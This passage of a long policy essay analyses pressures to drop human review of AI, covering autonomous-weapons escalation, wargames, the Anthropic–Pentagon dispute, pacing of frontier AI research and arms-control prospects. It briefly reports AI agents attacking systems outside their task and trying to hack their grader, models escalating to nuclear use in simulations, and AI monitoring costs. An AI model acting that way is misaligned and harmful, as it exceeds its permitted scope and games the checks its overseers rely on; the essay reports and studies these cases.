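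The case for keeping people in the loop is stronger for nuclear launch decisions. Warning systems have produced several false alarms and there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so delay has always helped so far. This also makes it easier for governments to promise human control of nuclear launch than human control of drones.

### How two fast systems could start a fight

Escalation can be accidental, when it follows from something nobody intended, such as a misfire. It can also be inadvertent, when one side acts on purpose but does not expect the other to see the act as a provocation. Fast systems could produce either kind. For example:

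1. A patrol drone from country A drifts towards a warship from country B.
2. The warship's software jams the drone.
3. A's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the warship.
4. The warship's software fires at the launcher on A's coast.

Each rule is defensible, and each country may have tested its own system thoroughly, but they can't test the two together because neither will share its software with the other. If each of the three responses takes five seconds, the two countries have exchanged fire within 15 seconds. Having a person consider each response for five minutes would stretch this to 15 minutes, which gives someone time to call the other side.

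One slow side is enough to interrupt this chain, whereas in the two-player game described earlier, each party that delegated added its own share of harm. Suppose instead that accidents happen only if both sides delegate, and that they lower each side's payoff by 6. If s is still 1 and g is still 3, a side that delegates alone gets 3 and its rival gets −4. If both delegate, each gets −6. A side that is certain its rival will delegate now does better by keeping its reviewers, because it gets −4 instead of −6.

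Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants to be the only one that delegates, and gains if it can convince the other that it has already committed to doing so. Proof that a rival has kept its reviewers therefore gives a side reason to delegate, whereas in an assurance game the same proof would calm a fearful party.

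The Lowy Institute's article recounts a version of the Cuban missile crisis imagined by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry autonomous weapons that fire at any Soviet ship crossing the line. If Moscow knows this, it alone chooses between peace and war, and it might well turn its ships back. But Moscow could think the Americans are bluffing. Its ships would then sail on, and the weapons would start a war that neither government wanted.

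### RAND's wargame

Players in a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, sent this kind of signal by switching their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, according to RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the work, described the scenario as a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all four countries have AI and autonomous weapons.

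In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic. China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a Japanese port, but this achieved nothing and confused the Americans.

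China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The Americans said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

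RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that the other side wants to de-escalate. China had mostly let machines decide while people crewed its ships. The Americans and Japanese had mostly let people decide and used drones, which RAND considers much safer because people can hold back and nobody dies when a drone is lost. But China decided when to escalate and they spent the game reacting, which is the disadvantage Robert Work feared.

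The moves in the game give only weak support to the conclusion about speed. The first deaths followed from a deliberate decision by the side that had kept people in charge. A puzzling blockade and the feeling that sinking empty ships was of little consequence seem to have done more harm than fast reactions. RAND calls its report exploratory, and it rests heavily on a single game. Neither country had deployed such forces on a large scale at the time, so the players had to guess how the machines would behave, and other players might well have made different moves.

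Newer games have AI models as the players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put leading language models through seven simulated nuclear crises, with 30 possible moves ranging from withdrawal to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. A critique in *War on the Rocks* calls the study thoughtful and more cautious than most of the headlines about it.

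League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not get it. They had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. If this holds up, the wording of an order could matter more than the choice of model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models invent their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, and they do not know which difference between the studies mattered.

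These newer studies do not answer RAND's original question, because their models played national leaders who took turns, whereas the danger in a "flash war" comes from weapons that react to each other before any leader has acted.

### Do commanders want to let go?

Armies have strong reasons of their own to keep control. A drone that attacks the wrong hill, or its own side, helps the enemy. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, expects this to discourage reckless delegation, because militaries want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own forces. When an army bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, it benefits from restraint whatever its rivals do. This is probably the main reason officers still insist on a human in the loop even though US policy doesn't require one.

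Scharre also explains why this instinct may not be enough. Armed forces are used to accidents, which killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in service. They will also take risks to get a weapon they want. The V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, its testers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19.

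Bureaucracy doesn't guarantee caution either, since an army can be slow to adopt AI and still rush the testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Commanders' desire for control also depends on whom a mistake would harm. A commander quickly notices a weapon that kills his own soldiers. The United States lost no troops or equipment in the Minab strike, and months later its leaders had not ordered a routine review. Commanders who want reliable weapons will keep people involved where mistakes would hurt their own forces, but that protects foreign civilians much less.

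### Is it an arms race?

Scharre's 2021 article argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two comparable rivals drive up each other's military budgets abnormally fast. Budgets normally grow by 4 or 5% a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. That is nowhere near the scale of the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War.

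In late 2025 he put the share at roughly 1% and told Rodriguez that the real contest was an "adoption competition" over whose organisation could make good use of the technology. Spending up to that point supports him, but the test could hardly have come out any other way. If AI accounts for 1% of a budget and a government doubles its AI spending in a year, the whole budget grows by only 1%. Because software is cheap next to battleships, two countries could compete intensely over AI and never meet Wallace's definition.

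Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous even though it is not an arms race. In the same article, he warns that the security dilemma could make both sides lose control over the pace of war, and that talk of a race could lead governments to skip testing. People who quote his title to show that the pressure is imaginary have misread him, because he was disputing the label and the budget figures.

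American policy has since moved towards speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an "AI First" strategy, and a few days later the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas. According to the Lowy Institute's article, he recommended Elon Musk's method of "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell". Some requirements surely should go, but testing and human review are requirements too, and people in a hurry are most likely to see those as delays.

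In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and a target date of 1 October 2027, and that it needs legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test a way of buying weapons in which soldiers and entrepreneurs work together and keep changing the equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own part of the command.

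Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need to adapt, not the superiority of any type of drone. He wants speed mostly in buying and improving weapons, and an army can buy drones quickly while still requiring a person to approve each strike. But replacing weapons faster leaves less time to test them, as Scharre warned.

The evidence about China and Russia is much thinner. Scharre's article cites Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a Chinese army college, among those who have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers call the same idea "hyperwar". In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) counts his statement among the exaggerated forecasts that have distorted the debate.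 Neither Chen's hypothesis nor Putin's claim is military doctrine or shows whether a Chinese or Russian officer has to approve a strike.

Chinese and Russian planners can read Hegseth's speeches, just as Americans read Putin's. In 2021 Scharre advised governments to avoid claiming there was an AI arms race and to invest visibly in testing and human control, so that rivals would have less reason to cut corners. Chinese planners looking at American policy in 2026 would see a new command, a war in which AI helped hit 1,000 targets in a day, and a defence secretary promising to go faster.

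## What does restraint cost a company, and can a law make rivals share it?

The Pentagon's drive for speed has brought it into conflict with Anthropic, a supplier that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk. The dispute is a rare case where outsiders can see what a company loses by insisting on human control.

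### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could deploy Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, which include fully autonomous weapons because US policy permits those that pass a senior review.

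Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human oversight, and offered to help with research to improve them. The company did not oppose such weapons in principle. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out products that an adversary might sabotage. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract.

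The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering a further challenge. Unless that succeeds, the Pentagon can keep its restrictions under the second power.

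OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. It published part of the contract, which allows all lawful uses but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That exception is narrow, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each strike and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI said that running its models only in the cloud was a second safeguard, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

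Anthropic's refusal does not stop the Pentagon from building these weapons with another company's models. In the two-player game, Anthropic gave up its position (g) and probably reduced the shared harm (r) very little. Anthropic could afford the lost business. It still listed on the stock market in November, and its prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

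A law that bound the Pentagon would take the decision away from suppliers. The Senate's draft defence bill would in effect require that a person be able to supervise and stop each weapon. If it passed, building a fully autonomous weapon would no longer be a lawful purpose, and no company would lose business by refusing to help.

### When AI does the research

AI companies also have to decide how closely to supervise the AI that works for them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

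As agents improve, human review accounts for more of what slows research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. An agent attempts them, a researcher spends 20 minutes checking each result, and people redo whatever the agent got wrong.

| Tasks the agent gets right | Hours spent redoing failures | Hours spent checking | Checking as a share of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
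| 25% | 225 | 33 | 13% |
| 50% | 150 | 33 | 18% |
| 80% | 60 | 33 | 36% |
| 95% | 15 | 33 | 69% |

Nobody would think of dropping human checks when only 25% of an AI's results are correct, but at 95%, checking takes up most of the staff's time and usually finds nothing. Review also causes delays. An agent that finishes an experiment at midnight may have to wait until morning for someone to read the results, while a rival's agents, working without review, have moved on to the next experiment.

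A laboratory has its own reasons to catch ordinary mistakes, since a wrong result spoils the experiments that build on it. It has less reason to pay for protection against dangers that fall on everyone. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

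Companies can replace some human checking with software that watches the agents and alerts staff, but this also takes resources. SmarterX's *openai pauses frontier ai training*, a consultancy's summary, puts the computing power used for OpenAI's monitoring at 20% of that used to run the monitored models. It also reports that OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

### What six weeks' delay is worth

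*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two forms of restraint that Amodei announced at Anthropic on 30 November. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

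Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

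Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. Their median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so low because it assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A model that starts training in January can use everything the company has learned since November. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers in those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, to take an invented figure, the loss would be 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

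A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this proposal and the 14-day version would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of instead limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's computing power.

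| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
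| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | A runaway acceleration of AI research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also assume that a company keeps to the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

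Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could release its next product six weeks late, which matters to customers, while its underlying research loses only a few days. The main purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment, and an estimate of when capabilities arrive does not measure those improvements.

Investors did not seem worried by the cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

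Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another thought a false statement this public would provoke a whistleblower. A rival deciding whether to match the pause would want better evidence than these guesses.

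### The race to the top

Amodei believes a careful company can get its rivals to follow its example without any agreement, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

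If Amodei is right, restraint costs a company less than it appears to, because keeping its reviewers helps it attract better staff. This is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and that cost less than losing a good engineer. It is less likely to work for human review of AI research, because a candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports but not how many seconds its staff spend on each result from an AI agent. Amodei bases his claim on his own experience of hiring and offers no figures.

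He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, improving them doesn't make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence.

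Amodei no longer thinks setting an example is enough. His September essay proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. The November essay also outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments and testing, let the government block dangerous models, and impose the waiting period.

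David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, replied to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks companies should have no part in setting the pace, because they will follow their interests whenever those conflict with their principles. Karpf points out that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to postpone selling shares.

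Karpf is also doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. They would earn far less than the engineers they work alongside, and many would end up applying for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

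The November proposals address part of this, since the law would compel every leading company to admit evaluators and would let the government stop a model. They don't address Karpf's complaint that Anthropic is helping to write its own rules and favours regulation that gives it an advantage. He may be right about testing requirements that Anthropic already meets. His complaint is less convincing for the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company has the best model for doing research.

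### Why rivals cannot simply agree

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The companies could avoid this pressure by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking it can be a crime, and anyone who suffers a loss can sue for three times the damage. A company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. But rivals risk breaking the law if they promise one another to release products later or develop them more slowly, because customers then lose the benefit of competition.

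Good intentions do not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Much of the case for slowing AI by agreement relies on the same argument.

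There is a good reason for the rule. An agreement to hold back a technology can easily serve the companies at the public's expense, and a court can't always tell whether it does. In 1969 the US government accused the big car makers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it.

Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards if the standards are open to all and no stricter than their purpose requires. A common standard for how staff check an AI agent's work would be easier to defend than a joint promise to wait 60 days. Competitors may also lobby together for a law. No court has ruled on an agreement between AI companies to slow down, so the legal limits are uncertain.

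*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes one such scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and notifies the others, who stop similar work too. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper treats antitrust law as a leading obstacle, and one version of the scheme avoids it by making the pause a legal requirement. Amodei also concedes that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" without government support.

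### A promise to the President

The companies have made one joint commitment with the government's blessing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, together with executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy leading models to set up four layers of control:

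1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. Companies should also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

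The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

None of the four layers requires a person to approve what an AI system does, or limits how fast a company may go. A company can comply with all four while AI agents do all its research and software does all the monitoring.

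The accord also does little to reassure rivals about one another. In an assurance game, a company will hold back if it is confident that the others are doing the same, so an outside audit could be very useful. But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and competitors learn the results only if that company chooses to share them. The companies could make the accord more valuable by exchanging audit results at their regular meetings, although they would need legal advice about how much they could share.

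### Rivals beyond the law's reach

Unlike the accord, a law can force rivals to take the same precautions, as the Market Access Rule did when it made every American broker run the same checks. But an American law on AI research would not bind developers in China. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would limit how long a purely American slowdown could last.

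Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow its AI development and still stay ahead of China. He sees its main advantage as having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. His reasoning is that as AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has. He acknowledges that the argument weakens if export controls on chips fail or if China pools its computing power and American companies do not.

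Lifland reaches a different conclusion because he thinks much more time is needed. If making superintelligent AI safe takes many years, no plausible American lead is long enough, and only an international agreement would allow enough time. He and Parrack disagree mainly about whether a short slowdown would achieve anything, and less about how large its downsides would be.

### Doctors who sign in bulk

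American health insurance offers an older example of nominal review, and of a law that tries to prevent it. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used software to find claims for tests or treatments that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Its doctors then signed the denials in batches. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

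At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. At ten minutes per claim, it would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 145 full-time doctors over the two months. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and that nobody went without care because the patients had already been treated.

An insurer loses little by wrongly denying a claim. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people insured through the federal government's online marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. The patient or the hospital bears the rest of the cost, so an insurer that reads each claim carefully spends more than rivals that don't, and gets little in return.

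California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to all health insurers that the state regulates. Software may not deny, delay or change care because it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. Software can still approve claims by itself, which keeps the cost of the rule down because insurers pay for human judgement only when a mistake would hurt the patient.

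Because the rule applies equally to competing insurers, none of them can undercut the others by automating its refusals. But it leaves a large gap, because federal law prevents states from regulating the health plans that many big employers fund themselves, and federal rules govern most of what private Medicare plans do.

It is unknown whether the law has made reviews more careful. Before SB 1120, Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature, and California required a qualified professional to make such decisions. The new law gives regulators access to the software but sets no minimum time for a review. Comparing denial rates and review times before and after January 2025 would be a first step, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Insurers' computers probably record when each doctor opens and signs a case. Regulators could demand those records, just as the UK's financial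 regulator demanded records to find the hidden races on the London Stock Exchange.

### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

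For most systems this amounts to a human on the loop. The Article requires advance approval only for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law for police, border or asylum work. The second check doubles the staff time and may add less protection than it seems to if both people tend to trust the computer, as the London police officers did.

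The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies outside Europe must also comply if they sell these systems there, so a foreign rival can't gain European customers by leaving out the oversight. This is an advantage over California's law, which covers only the state's own insurers.

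But Article 14 would have made little difference to any of the companies discussed here. The Act exempts AI that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as military systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance, but not a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim.

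## Which forms of competition could an agreement limit?

No regulator can make rival states keep their human reviewers, so the states would have to agree on it among themselves.

States might agree to restrict particular military uses of AI, though a ban on all of them is probably unworkable, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. States at the time did restrict a few industrial products, such as exploding bullets.

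An agreement is worth making when delegation gives a party a large advantage over its rivals but does serious harm to all parties, including that one. If the advantage is small, each party can keep its reviewers at little disadvantage, even without an agreement. If the shared harm is small, the parties gain little by agreeing.

### Four tests

Four questions help to pick out the candidates:

1. How much does a party gain over its rivals by acting without human approval?
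2. How much damage does delegation do to all the rivals, including those that keep their reviewers?
3. How many parties are capable of it?
4. Can outsiders tell a violation from something the agreement allows?

A large speed advantage makes an agreement more necessary but harder to keep. In the original two-player game (s = 1, g = 3, r = 2), each party is 3 points better off if both keep their reviewers than if neither does, and a party that cheats while its rival complies gains 2 points. If g rises to 10, each party still gains 3 points from mutual restraint, but cheating now gains 9. In the yearly version of the game, a party then has to value next year at least 75% as much as this year to keep complying, up from 40%. The best candidates for an agreement are therefore forms of competition where delegation gives enough of an advantage to start a race, but not enough for a cheater to win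 it before anyone notices.

The number of capable parties matters because an agreement between two rivals can fail because of a third country. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that a treaty banning medium-range missiles did not bind China, then broke the treaty, which collapsed in 2019.

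It is hard to tell violations from compliance because inspections can make the inspected state less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly for this reason. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. An inspector who checks that officers approve each strike might also learn how quickly they can respond.

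### Six candidates

Nobody has measured these quantities. The ratings are judgements, and an expert on any one row might reasonably change them.

| What AI would do without approval | Speed advantage | Shared harm | Capable parties | Can outsiders spot a violation? | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch nuclear weapons | Small for most | Extreme | Nine states | Hardly | Good, even without inspection |
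| Retaliate automatically | Small to medium | Very large | Nine states with nuclear weapons, dozens with others | Sometimes | Fair |
| Attack people with autonomous weapons | Medium and rising | Medium | Dozens of states, plus armed groups | Rarely | Poor, unless the rule is narrow |
| Select targets | Usually small | Small for the rivals, large for civilians | Dozens of states | Hardly | Poor |
| Attack computer networks | Large | Large | Many states, companies and criminals | Hardly | Very poor |
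| Carry out all AI research | Very large | Possibly extreme | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Partly | Uncertain, but the most valuable |

A government with missiles hidden at sea gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch them. More capable AI may not change this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not guarantee a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys and vary its routines. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

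Scharre and Lamberth doubt that an adversary could observe what role AI plays in a state's nuclear command. Being unable to check compliance matters less here because there is little reason to cheat. But a state with few missiles and no submarines would gain more from a quick launch, so its government might not sign an agreement.

Automatic retaliation, in which a system strikes back by itself when it detects an attack, is attractive mainly because it makes a threat believable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, calls automating the response the ultimate way to do this and mentions the "doomsday machine" imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn. Such a machine deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that wants deterrence has to reveal that it is violating the agreement. A state that only wants to be sure of revenge can keep its system secret, as the Soviet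 Union did with the partly automatic Perimeter. Each side also gains by committing itself first, as in the game of chicken, so an agreement would be easier to reach before either has done so.

Autonomous weapons that attack people are most useful where jamming cuts the link to a pilot. They are cheap, and from the outside a drone that picks its own victims may look the same as one that a person flies. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of such drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, because rivals can see whether an army has them. The war in Ukraine has made this much less realistic, because it is hard to imagine either army giving up its drones. A ban only on autonomous weapons that hunt people, and not on those that attack vehicles or missiles, would require armies to give up less but would be harder to check.

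The harm from AI target selection falls mostly on civilians, as it did at Minab, so rival states have little reason to bargain over it. A state could restrict the practice through its own laws without losing much, because buildings stay in place while people review the targets.

Offensive cyber agents are the worst candidates for an agreement. They could give an attacker a big advantage, criminals can run the same software as governments, and victims often can't tell who attacked them. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AI tools for defending a network share much of their design with tools for attacking one. A bank that used an AI agent to test its own security would be running the kind of software the agreement was supposed to ban.

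Automated AI research involves the fewest parties and possibly the highest stakes. Outsiders can see the enormous data centres it needs, but not what the computers are doing. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that states might manage to control the development of superintelligence, even if inspections revealed more than those states would like.

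Such an agreement may not work, for several reasons. A company or country might gain an unbeatable lead before anyone noticed it was cheating. AI also has great commercial value, unlike chemical or biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies would therefore keep advancing AI even if armed forces stopped competing, and that armed forces would do so even if companies stopped. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. A laboratory could also employ one person to approve everything and claim that its research was not fully automated.

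### Why states gave up some weapons and kept others

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from the poisoned arrows of ancient India to modern cluster bombs. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a restriction and whether they can make it work. States want one when a weapon seems horrible but is not very useful, and usefulness matters more than horror. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which cause far more suffering.

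A restriction works best when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, rivals can see whether others comply, and few countries need to join. Total bans have usually done better than rules about how to use a weapon. In the early twentieth century, states tried to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and air raids on cities while keeping their submarines and bombers, but those limits collapsed in wartime. A complete ban on using gas was much easier to understand and keep.

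By this standard, "a person must authorise every nuclear launch" is a good rule, but the Pentagon directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a bad one, because two governments could both claim to follow it while doing quite different things.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that it made little or no difference whether an agreement was legally binding. Armies held back in wartime mainly because they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind, as in the repeated game.

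One objection to their emphasis on usefulness is that a weapon looks less useful once armies have given it up. They partly answer this with exceptions, which show that states sometimes give up weapons that work. The mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it hard to breathe, see and aim. Many armies could also build lasers that permanently blind people, but none has fielded them since a ban in 1995.

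### Battleships, and then cruisers

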